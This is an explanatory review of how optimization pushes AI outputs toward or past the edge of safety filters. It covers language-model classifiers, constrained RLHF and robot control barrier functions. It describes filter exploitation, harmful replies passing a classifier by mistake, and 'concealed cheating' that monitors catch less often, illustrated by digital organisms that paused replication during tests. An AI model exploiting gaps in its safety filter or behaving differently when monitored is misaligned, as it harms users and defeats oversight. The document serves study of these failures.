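# When optimization pushes a system's outputs to the edge of its own safety filter

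## The generator, the filter and the feedback between them

A safety filter sits between an AI system and the people or machines that receive its outputs. It estimates how risky each output is and blocks, changes or penalizes those it rates too risky. AI companies use such filters on chat assistants, and control engineers use them on drones, robot arms and self-driving cars. The filtered systems are usually also optimized, through training or a search over many candidates, to produce outputs that do well on some objective, such as user approval or success at a task. When a filter rules out some of the outputs the objective favors, the optimization continues among the rest. It may then favor outputs that barely pass, or harmful outputs that the filter passes by mistake.

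### An assistant behind a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One part is an output classifier, a language model fine-tuned to read a reply while the assistant is writing it. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful, and the reply stops if that estimate exceeds a set value.

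The assistant in this system is the *generator*, and a reply that the classifier has not yet acted on is a *proposal*. The classifier's estimate is the *filter score*, where higher means riskier, and the set value is the *threshold*. A single high estimate is enough to stop a reply, so the score for the whole reply is the highest one it receives along the way. *True harm* is the risk that the score is meant to estimate, which here is how much a reply would actually help someone building a weapon. Nobody measures true harm when the decision is made.

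A proposal y has a filter score s(y) and a true harm h(y). It passes the filter when s(y) ≤ t, where t is the threshold, and its *margin* is t − s(y). With a threshold of 0.50, a reply that scores 0.10 has a margin of 0.40, and a reply that scores 0.49 has a margin of 0.01. Engineers also use "margin" for a buffer they add deliberately, for example by blocking everything that scores above 0.40 when they believe danger starts at 0.50.

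*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the filter that scores exchanges in two stages. A probe that needs little compute monitors the assistant's internal activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's score and 0.45 on the classifier's. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

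To compare classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A threshold chosen this way reflects how many refusals the operator will accept, not how much harm anyone has judged tolerable, so a score just below it doesn't mean that a reply is just below a known level of danger.

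### What the filter does, and what comes back

A filter can simply block a proposal, or it can also have the generator produce another. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a pipeline that produces the alternatives in advance. The generator writes N candidate replies, a safety model discards the ones it rates unsafe, and a reward model, which is trained to score quality, picks the best of the rest. If no candidate survives, the pipeline returns nothing.

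A third response is to replace the proposal with something safer. Anthropic's help pages describe a version in which the model itself changes. When a classifier flags a request, such as one for code that exploits a software flaw, Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 may fall back to Opus 4.8. With the Claude Fable models, users can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again.

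Control engineering has more exact forms of replacement. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys filters for reinforcement learning, training in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn reward. Some filters swap an unsafe action for a random safe one or for a fixed emergency maneuver. Others project it, meaning they substitute the nearest action that the check can verify as safe. A third group masks unsafe actions so that the generator can't choose them. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so executed actions pile up there even if the generator has no bias toward the edge.

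Finally, a filter can penalize a proposal by subtracting something from its reward during training.

How much the filter shapes the generator depends on what feedback the generator receives. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses ideas from evolutionary biology to analyze AI training and points out that an output filter doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so by itself it exerts no selection on the model. Developers can also withhold feedback deliberately. Hochberg reports that OpenAI lets training samples keep their rewards even when its misalignment monitors flag them, because acting on the flags might select for misbehavior that the monitors miss.

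Some optimization pressure remains even when the filter's verdicts don't update the generator's weights. In the pipeline of Wachi and colleagues, no verdict reaches the generator, but the reward model still selects the highest-scoring candidate that passed the filter, so the optimization happens in the search around the generator. Developers can also feed verdicts back manually. Hochberg counts the choice of which model version to release as selection among models, and cites the 27 variants that Meta tested privately on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

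When the filter's feedback reaches the generator, the least informative form is pass or fail, as when a developer trains a model only on outputs that the filter accepted. A score gives more information because it distinguishes a reply at 0.49 from one at 0.10. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a tighter coupling of this sort as future work, in which classifier signals would feed directly into the sampling of replies.

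A filter that replaces actions gives the trainer a further choice, for which Krasowski and colleagues list four options:

- the generator's own action, paired with the reward that the executed safe action earned
- the same pair, minus a penalty whenever the filter had to step in
- the safe action and its reward
- both the penalized proposal and the safe action

Under the first option, an unsafe proposal receives the reward its safe substitute earned, so the immediate reward does not penalize repeating the proposal.

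### Four outcomes

Optimizing a system whose outputs pass through a filter can have several outcomes, which differ in who gets hurt and when. The scores below are invented, and the filter's threshold is 0.50.

| Outcome | Filter score of the proposal | Truly harmful? | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 0.05 | No | The reply |
| Boundary-hugging | 0.48 | Yes or no | The reply |
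| Filter exploitation | 0.05 or 0.48 | Yes | The harmful reply |
| Filter dependence | 0.90 | Yes | A refusal or a substitute |

*Boundary-hugging* refers only to how close a reply's score is to the filter's threshold. A pharmacology student who asks about lethal doses may get a reply that scores 0.48, helps with an exam and harms nobody, and an operator who wants a useful assistant may want many such replies. The danger is that a small margin leaves little room for scoring errors. If score and harm are measured on the same scale, an underestimate of 0.03 is enough to let through a reply that should have scored above the threshold.

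*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same situation in engineering design, where an optimizer must respect a limit but has only a learned approximation of it. If the learned limit constrains the optimizer, the solution lies exactly on the learned boundary. In the paper's experiments, a pipe design that the approximation accepts can leave a junction of a water network below its minimum pressure.

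That pipe design is a case of *filter exploitation*, in which a harmful output passes because the filter is wrong about it. Wachi and colleagues call this "safety hacking" and define it purely by its result, as a returned reply that satisfies the learned safety check but violates the true criterion. The definition doesn't require a small margin. A harmful reply in a style absent from the classifier's training data could score 0.05, so a comfortable score doesn't prove that a reply is safe.

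In *filter dependence*, the generator proposes unsafe outputs and the filter catches them, much as a learner driver may rely on the instructor's brake. Users see no harm while the filter works, and anyone who logs only what users receive won't notice the problem. The harm comes when the filter fails or someone removes it, as developers sometimes do. Hochberg recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI ran several models without their usual safety classifiers to measure their full hacking ability.

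None of these outcomes requires the generator to know about the filter or want to evade it. In Wachi and colleagues' pipeline, the candidates are drawn independently from a fixed model, so no draw can adapt to the filter. In training, Hochberg argues, it is enough that behaviors vary, earn different rewards, and become more likely when they are better rewarded. The same conditions are enough in systems without minds. When the researcher Ofria deleted digital organisms (small self-copying programs) that replicated faster than their parents, the population evolved to pause replication during tests. Hochberg therefore defines concealed cheating as cheating that a monitor catches less often, whatever the reason. The analogy with evolution understates what training can do, because mutation is undirected, whereas gradient-based training moves behavior toward higher expected reward. Training can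 therefore produce undetected variants as well as keep those that arise by chance.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

The Arbital entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* is an early statement of the worry. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Suppose a search ranks option X highest, and the designers add a penalty P that they think covers everything like X. The new best option may be X′, the one most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

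The entry's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, and the programmers penalize that. It switches to cocaine, so they penalize every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts to research a new drug. They forbid it to administer drugs at all, and it plans to pay people to administer them. After a patch, the behavior can look fine for a while. The problem returns when the AI becomes more capable and gains options that the programmers didn't foresee when they wrote the last patch.

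Arbital gives three preconditions. First, the system must choose actions by their consequences, so that the criterion that favored a forbidden action also favors similar ones. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can list all the relevant similar actions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a complete check of the board shows that no other square plays almost like the center. Third, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need to keep adding patches to specify which positions are good.

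Arbital's evidence that the pattern occurs comes from law. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely satisfies the letter of the rule. Arbital grants that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms, and the rest of its case is argument rather than evidence.

An assistant's replies clearly meet two of the preconditions, since language is rich and no one has a full definition of a harmful reply. The remaining one depends on how hard training or search pushes for something the filter forbids. X′ is "nearest" to X in the sense that it is similar in kind, which doesn't mean it is close to the threshold. If the filter has a gap where X′ lies, X′ may pass by a wide margin. The argument therefore predicts filter exploitation more directly than boundary-hugging.

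Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he agreed with most of this but read it as a case against one kind of design. A system that maximizes something "except for these bad cases" looked so hopeless to him that he didn't expect anyone to build it. Someone answered that the disagreement was instead about whether advanced systems will maximize over a rich space of options at all. A trained assistant behind a classifier is at least a mild form of the design Christiano expected nobody to build, although its makers don't rely on the exclusions alone.

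Arbital's own remedy is to list permitted strategies instead of forbidden ones. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, suggests changing how the system interprets a patch. A system that treats "avoid X" only as a rule tends to switch to a similar strategy, X′. If it also treats being told to avoid X as evidence about what the speaker cares about, it can generalize beyond X. People have a true utility U that they can't write down and a best attempt W. Armstrong would give the AI the goal W + Δ, where Δ encodes the ways W is likely to fall short.

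In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point per turn. With no other rule, it runs over a baby. With a penalty of 100 for hitting the baby, it steers around the baby but crushes some vases. If the robot infers from labeled examples that people value about one in six unfamiliar objects, at 10 points each, its best route takes nine turns and risks two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3. If people raise their estimate after each accident and it is still too low each time, the robot can extrapolate from the pattern of corrections and become more careful than its instructions require.

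Wei Dai, another commenter, asked how the AI would discover an uncertainty that people had left out of Δ, and warned that optimizing a permanently fuzzy goal could waste enormous resources. Armstrong conceded that the general scheme was underdeveloped and claimed only that the problem can be beaten in certain circumstances. An ordinary filter doesn't create those circumstances, because pass-or-fail feedback gives X′ the same credit as a reply with nothing objectionable in it. A generator would therefore treat a block as evidence about similar replies only if something else in its training rewarded that inference.

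### Goodhart's law

The "Goodhart" of Armstrong's title is the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone starts to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a version that fits filters closely. A regulator cares about a true goal G(s) for each state s of some system but can act only on a proxy M(s). The regulator picks a cutoff c and permits every state with M(s) ≥ c. A safety filter does the same if a low filter score counts as a high M.

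The cutoff alone creates selection pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant show two ways this can make the proxy diverge from the goal. Part of a high proxy value comes from measurement noise, so the state's true value tends to be lower than the proxy suggests. Selection can also push the system into regions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Neither effect requires an opponent, and Manheim and Garrabrant put agents with their own goals in a separate "adversarial" category. The regulator's rule determines which states are permissible, but with a safety filter, the generator's objective determines where among them the system ends up.

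## Why the best permitted output often lies on the limit

Constrained optimization is the mathematics of finding the best option that satisfies a limit. It gives the conditions under which the permitted output that scores highest on the generator's objective is exactly at the filter's threshold.

Suppose that, for a single prompt, a reply with filter score x has usefulness 10x − x². (Scores here run well past 1 to keep the arithmetic easy.) A refusal scores 0 and is useless. Adding detail raises both score and usefulness until x = 5, where usefulness peaks at 25. Beyond that, more detail makes the reply worse. The slope, or usefulness gained per extra unit of score, is 10 − 2x.

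With a threshold of 3, usefulness is still rising at the threshold, with a slope of 4, so any reply that scores below 3 is less useful than one that scores slightly more. The best permitted reply therefore scores exactly 3, with a usefulness of 21 and a margin of zero. With a threshold of 6, the reply at the peak passes with a margin of 1. Raising the threshold to 7 or to 100 would not change which reply is best.

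The *multiplier*, usually written λ, is the rate at which the best attainable usefulness grows as the limit is loosened. Economists call it a shadow price. Moving the threshold from 3 to 3.1 raises the best attainable usefulness from 21 to 21.39, or roughly 4 per unit, and λ at a threshold of 3 is exactly 4. With the threshold at 6, λ is 0. The multiplier also allows the limit to be replaced with a penalty, by subtracting λ(x − t) from usefulness, where t is the threshold, and maximizing the result with no limit. With λ = 4 and t = 3, the new objective is 10x − x² − 4(x − 3), which peaks at x = 3, the same reply as before.

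At the best permitted score x*, the two quantities always satisfy

λ × (t − x*) = 0.

This condition, called complementary slackness, means that either the margin is zero because the optimum touches the limit, or the multiplier is zero because the limit makes no difference. With a threshold of exactly 5, both are zero. A limit with a positive multiplier is called an *active constraint*.

### When to expect boundary-hugging

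Many different replies can share a score, so the relevant curve is the usefulness of the best reply available at each score. If that curve is still rising at the threshold, optimization pushes replies toward the threshold. For a bread recipe request, the curve peaks near a score of zero, and a filter for weapons content has no effect on the answer. For a question about lethal doses, it may peak well above the threshold. The same generator and filter can therefore produce replies close to the threshold on one topic and far from it on another.

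The curve must have a single peak for its slope at the threshold to show whether the best permitted reply lies there. Suppose usefulness peaks at a score of 1, dips, and climbs again toward the threshold without regaining its earlier height. The best reply then scores 1, even though usefulness is rising at the threshold. Optimization can also stop short of the optimum, and developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which spreads replies over a range of scores. Noisy pass-or-fail feedback can also favor replies that keep some distance from the threshold. The prediction that outputs lie on the limit applies most clearly to exact solvers, such as a route planner whose shortest path around an obstacle touches it.

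### A limit on the average

A deployed filter usually checks outputs one at a time, while training often limits an average. The standard framework for this kind of training is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which a system acts in a series of states and receives a reward and a cost at each step. The goal is to maximize expected total reward while keeping expected total cost within a set limit.

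The optimum is different when the limit applies to the average score. Suppose one prompt has usefulness 10x − x², as before, and another has usefulness 2x − x², which peaks at a score of 1.

| Limit of 2 applies to | Scores | Average score | Total usefulness | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 17 | 6 and 0 |
| The average | 4 and 0 | 2 | 24 | 2 for both |

Under the average limit, the optimizer can allocate the permitted risk wherever it adds the most usefulness. It moves risk from the second prompt to the first until both slopes equal 2, which puts the first output at twice the limit. Neither output scores near 2, so only the average is at the limit, and someone who looked for individual outputs near the limit would find none.

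*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with whole episodes. A policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. A single multiplier can't correct this, because its updates depend only on the gap between mean cost and budget.

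They then measured the gap in five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25. On the task where they ran all five, only one algorithm kept its mean cost within budget, at 19. Its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, or 5.6 times the budget, and it earned little reward. Three others earned far more reward but exceeded the budget even on average, with mean costs of 47 to 52. Complementary slackness describes an optimum, which these runs evidently didn't reach.

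Tightening the limits didn't help. Even with penalties tied to the worst episodes, reward fell toward zero while cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. In simulated running tasks, where the cost counts time steps above a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and kept reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest this is because safe episodes with high reward are common in the running tasks and rare in the navigation tasks.

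Optimization also uses up a limit on how often something may go wrong. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) lets an agent overspend its budget in at most a fraction δ of runs. The derivation shows that when the multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the agent overspends in exactly that fraction. If overspending helps with the task, an agent allowed to overspend in up to 5% of runs will therefore do so in 5% of them.

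### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write replies that score well with a reward model, which is itself trained on people's preferences. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a limit on harm. Crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation and self-harm. The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a *cost model*, whose output serves as the filter score. It is trained to score unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below.

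Dai and colleagues first wrote down the limit they wanted, which was a cost of at most zero for every reply to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they replaced it with a limit on expected cost:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where R is the reward, C is the cost, and d is a number the developers choose. The threshold on average cost is therefore −d. They set it to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to −3 in the other two, which required a margin on the average.

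Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so the algorithm searches for it during training. It alternates between updating the model on reward minus λ times cost and updating λ by the rule

ln λ(new) = ln λ + αλ(E[C] + d),

where α is a step size and a running average of recent costs stands in for E[C]. With the first round's starting values, λ = 1 and α = 0.01, an average cost 5 units above the threshold raises λ by about 5%. An average below the threshold lowers it. Since the rule works on the logarithm, λ can shrink toward zero but never reach it.

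Over the three rounds, the share of replies that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. The multiplier accounts for only part of this drop, because researchers also collected new attack prompts between rounds. But when Dai and colleagues instead fixed the penalty weight for a whole run, none of the seven weights they tried balanced the two goals as well.

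Later experiments show more directly that such limits can restrict the result. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports that a looser cost threshold produced a model with both higher reward and higher cost, as one would expect if the tighter limit had been reducing usefulness.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) derive complementary slackness for language models under an expected-cost limit, which means that expected cost equals the budget exactly whenever the best multiplier λ is positive. They tested this with best-of-n sampling, ranking each candidate by its reward minus λ times its cost. Expected cost fell as λ rose. It exceeded the limit when λ was below the calibrated value, which was 0.6 for a small Llama model, while higher values gave up helpfulness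 for more safety than the limit required.

The effect was much weaker when GPT-4o-mini graded the replies, and its ratings barely changed between no penalty and a heavy one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the grader, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated reward and cost models. That is plausible, but whether an output lies exactly on the limit still depends on the scores of one cost model.

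### A training run with both cases

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that take images as well as text. They capped the multiplier because unrestrained updates could make the model collapse. The starting model exceeded the cost threshold, so the multiplier rose quickly to its cap and stayed there while the model became less likely to write unsafe replies. The multiplier, cost and reward then oscillated, with cost staying near the threshold. Finally, cost and reward leveled off, and the multiplier fell from its cap to zero.

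The oscillating phase is consistent with an active constraint, and the final phase with a slack one. Under the update rule, the multiplier falls only while average cost is below the threshold, so the model must have had some margin on average by the end. If higher cost could still have raised reward, the weakening penalty should have let cost drift back up, but it didn't. Perhaps the model had by then learned replies with high reward and low cost, which would have put the most useful replies inside the limit, or training may have stopped before cost had time to climb. The curves are averages, so individual replies could have been on both sides of the threshold throughout.

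### Limits on each response

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the weakness of limits on average cost "safety compensation". If one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe reply can't offset an unsafe one. RePO's penalty weight can only rise, up to a cap, whereas a true multiplier can also fall.

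In one experiment they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average limit brought no improvement in safety, as one would expect when the limit is slack. RePO reduced the number of unsafe replies. Their main comparison was with Safe RLHF on two small open models:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Replies within the limit | Change in helpfulness |
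|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 |

With Llama, nearly a quarter of Safe RLHF's replies broke the limit, although the average was well within it. These rates come from the same cost model that guided RePO's training, so they probably favor RePO. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 68.60% of the RePO version's replies safe, against 45.91% for Safe RLHF. RePO's advantage was similar there, but both versions were rated safe much less often.

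In theory, a limit on every reply can't raise the best attainable usefulness, because it leaves the optimizer fewer options. In the two-prompt example, the limit lowered that maximum by 7 units. RePO's models were nevertheless more helpful than Safe RLHF's, which suggests that the Safe RLHF runs fell short of their optimum. RePO's replies also show little sign of being concentrated near the limit, since an average of −12.43 means that many of them were far below zero.

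In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each training example its own multiplier, like the separate values of 6 and 0 in the two-prompt example. For safety training, they require the probability of a refusal to exceed a set level on each unsafe prompt and to stay below another level on each safe one. Some examples may be mislabeled or have limits that are impossible to satisfy, so the method can loosen individual limits but penalizes doing so. They report smaller violations in the tail, with task performance largely intact.

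A limit can also apply to each response as the model writes it. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts every response with a safety budget and subtracts a harm score for each token. A response that exhausts its budget incurs a very large penalty. Harm scores can't be negative, so harmless text later in a response doesn't make up for an earlier violation. The system reached a safety rate of 91.04% with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF. The proof of near-certain safety assumes an exact solution, which the practical search only approximates.

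Limits on the shape of the whole cost distribution fall between limits on the average cost and limits on each response. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires the trained model to exceed any given level of cost no more often than a reference model does. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) adds up the costs of all the steps in an agent's task and gives extra weight to the runs with the highest totals.

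In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) keep the limit on average cost. They consider a limit on every possible response brittle, because training would then depend on the single worst violation. They replace the changing multiplier with a penalty of fixed weight that applies only when average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that average cost at the optimum exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight is at least the maximum reward divided by ε.

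Once such a penalty is strong enough to enforce the limit, making it stronger adds no margin. In the one-prompt example, with a threshold of 3 and a penalty of 2 for each unit above it, the best reply scores 4 because the extra usefulness outweighs the penalty. Raising the penalty to 4 per unit lowers the best reply's score to exactly 3, and raising it to 400 leaves the score at 3.

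## Planners and controllers that travel along a safety boundary

Boundary-hugging is easiest to see in route planning, where the limit is the surface of an obstacle. Suppose a robot, small enough to treat as a point, must get past a round pillar with a radius of 1 meter. The start and the goal are on opposite sides, each 2 meters from the pillar's center. The shortest route is 4.51 meters long. It runs straight until it touches the pillar, follows the surface for 1.05 meters, and then runs straight to the goal. A route that stays 10 centimeters away from the pillar is at least 4.62 meters long, so a planner that minimizes length chooses the route that touches the pillar.

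LaValle (2020), in *Shortest-Path Roadmaps*, notes that shortest paths around obstacles with corners also tend to graze the corners, which conflicts with keeping as much clearance as possible. If the rules forbid contact, no shortest path around a corner exists, because moving a path slightly closer to the corner always shortens it. The standard method therefore allows contact in the calculation, then moves the path slightly away from the obstacles before a robot uses it.

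Contact would do no harm if the map and the robot's movements were exact. Suppose instead that the robot's sideways error is Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Where the path touches the obstacle, half of all errors are in the direction of the obstacle, so the robot collides there about half the time. A gap lowers the risk, because only errors larger than the gap cause a collision:

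| Gap between path and obstacle | Chance of collision at that point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1.64σ | 5% |
| 2.33σ | 1% |
| 3σ | 0.1% |

*Trajectory Generation by Chance Constrained Nonlinear MPC with Probabilistic Prediction* (2020) gives the general formula. For an allowed collision probability φ, the gap is √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − 2φ), where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives areas under a Gaussian curve. With a σ of 5 centimeters, a risk of 5% requires a gap of about 8 centimeters, and a risk of 1% requires about 12. These risks apply at a single point, so a robot that passes ten obstacles with an independent 5% risk at each has a 40% chance of hitting at least one.

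### Control barrier functions

A planner chooses a whole path in advance, while a controller chooses the robot's next command many times a second. Control barrier functions are a common way to filter those commands. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) set out the theory in *Control Barrier Functions*. The generator here is the *nominal controller*, which engineers design for the task without considering the safety limit.

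Engineers first define the safe set by choosing a function h(x) of the system's state x that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. Since h is a safety margin, −h corresponds to the filter score, with a threshold of zero.

The second step limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. In its simplest form, the condition is

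dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 meters from the wall may approach at up to 2 meters per second, and a robot half a meter away at up to half a meter per second. At the wall itself, h may not fall at all. Some earlier methods required that h never fall anywhere, which would prevent a robot on the far side of the room from taking even one step toward the wall.

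In the third step, the filter passes the proposed command u₀ unchanged if it satisfies the condition. Otherwise, it projects u₀ onto the set of permitted commands, choosing the u that minimizes ‖u − u₀‖².

Suppose the controller keeps proposing 1 meter per second toward the wall and 1 meter per second along it. At half a meter from the wall, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 meters per second and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged. The distance then shrinks to 18 centimeters after one second, 7 after two and 2.5 after three. In the model, the robot never reaches the wall, but it is soon moving along the wall at full speed with almost no margin. The condition restricts only motion toward the boundary, and the filter makes the smallest correction that meets the condition, so it never adds extra clearance.

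Mootz and Akhavian (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions with Audio Risk Awareness for Robot Safe Navigation*, simulated a robot that had to pass two obstacles on a construction site. Without a filter, it cut into an obstacle by 24 centimeters on average. With a filter, it never broke the limit, but it reached the target in only 7 of 15 runs with circular barriers and 11 of 15 with elliptical ones. In the runs that reached the target, its closest approach averaged 8 centimeters with circular barriers and 5 with elliptical ones. Mootz and Akhavian attribute the failures to deadlock, in which the robot faces an obstacle and can't get around it.

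### Resting points on the boundary

If the proposed command points straight at the wall, the filter removes the component toward the wall, which is the whole command. The robot stops and stays there because the controller keeps proposing the same command. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that controllers of this kind can create resting points that attract nearby states, even in a linear system with one convex obstacle.

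Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, showed that the filter can create these resting points only on the boundary, where the nominal controller pushes directly out of the safe set. Changing α or choosing a different h for the same safe set doesn't move them. For motion in a plane around a bounded obstacle, they also found that the number of resting points is odd. If there are 2l − 1 of them, l are saddles, which the system approaches only from exceptional starting states. Such an obstacle therefore always creates at least one resting point, but that one may be a saddle, which rarely traps the system.

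In a small example, the controller's gains determine whether the robot stays stuck behind an obstacle. The goal is at the origin, and a round obstacle with a radius of 1 meter is centered at (2, 0). The controller proposes a velocity of −ax horizontally and −by vertically, where a and b are positive gains. At (3, 0), on the far side of the obstacle, the command points straight into the obstacle, so the robot rests there. If the robot is then pushed a small distance ε along the surface, the horizontal part of the command moves it farther around at a speed of about 3aε, and the vertical part moves it back at about bε. If b is less than 3a, the robot slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal. If b is greater than 3a, it returns to (3, 0) and stays, and two saddles appear farther around the surface, as the counting rule predicts.

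The filter is the same in both cases, so changing the generator alone can free the system from the trap. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, used training to find such changes. They simulated the filtered system from 512 random starts at a time and penalized distance from the goal along the way and at the end. Training adjusted the controller's gains, α, and the weights that determine which correction counts as smallest. Constraints on the training kept the unfiltered controller stable at every step.

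| Setting | Resting points before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disk | Two, one of them stable | None observed |
| Around one round obstacle | A stable one on the obstacle | One, unstable |
| Five elliptical obstacles in a box | Three stable, one unstable | Unstable ones only |

Nearby states converge to a stable point, but almost all of them move away from an unstable one. After training, every sampled start led to the goal. With a single obstacle, no controller of this type can do better than one unstable resting point. Chen and colleagues don't report what percentage of starts the stable points had captured, only that those starts filled a region of positive area and that many trajectories got stuck in the setting with five obstacles.

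*BubbleCBF* (Amani, Alyaseen and colleagues, 2026) tested a wheeled robot with a safety filter that could reduce its forward speed but not steer it. Out of 100 random starts, the robot got stuck in 2 at a target speed of 1 meter per second, 13 at 2.5 and 19 at 5. It never collided, whereas without a filter it collided in 5, 16 and 62 at those speeds. A real robot with the same filter got stuck in three of six trials. With the paper's own filter, which can also steer, neither robot got stuck.

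A generator that looks ahead can also avoid the trap. In *BIG-CBF* (2026), a robot with a barrier filter and no look-ahead succeeded in half of the scenes that required a sidestep and in none of the cluttered ones. With the same filter, a planner that predicted the results of its actions succeeded in every scene of both types. The filter was active 9% of the time with that planner and 30% of the time with a simpler one.

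A filtered system can also stay within its safety limit without ever settling. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) models a car whose filter keeps its sideslip angle, the angle between where it points and where it travels, at or below 2 degrees. Below 12.9 meters per second, the car always returns to driving straight. At 30 meters per second, the car would be stable without the filter. With the filter, a car that starts with no sideslip recovers only if it is initially turning at between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter still enforces the limit by steering harder and harder, but the car spins faster and faster.

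### A planner with wrong information

These results assume that the filter has accurate information about where the boundary is and how the system will move. In *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of those assumptions fails.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling. It draws 1,200 random action sequences, keeps the best 24, fits a new probability distribution to them and draws again from that distribution, for ten rounds in all. The robot carries out four actions before the planner starts over. This version of the method discards sequences whose predicted path breaks a limit, as long as others remain. It ranks the remaining sequences by their margin on the last limit in its list, so it favors clearance, unlike a planner that minimizes path length.

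The robot had to reach a goal without hitting a disk or leaving a square workspace. It had five runs in each of six scenarios. Distances have no units, and a negative clearance means the robot entered the disk.

| Scenario | Clearance from the disk | Closest distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method, no limits | −0.85 | 0.21 |
| Exact margins | +0.67 | 0.23 |
| Margins predicted by a neural network | +0.68 | 0.23 |
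| Same network, trained only on the area left of the disk | +0.61 | 3.31 |
| Exact margins plus random noise | +1.00 | 3.94 |
| Exact margins, wrong speed in the planner's model | −0.27 | 0.23 |

Errors in the margins made the planner too cautious. The robot stopped far short of the goal when the margins were noisy or when the network had not been trained on the area around the goal. An 80% error in the dynamics model's speed had the opposite effect. The robot reached the goal but broke limits in three of the five runs, both clipping the disk and leaving the workspace.

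The noise probably led to caution because a path passes only if its worst step passes. The lowest of eight noisy readings tends to be well below the true minimum, so many safe paths look unsafe. When the speed was wrong, each margin was correct for the predicted path, but the robot didn't follow that path.

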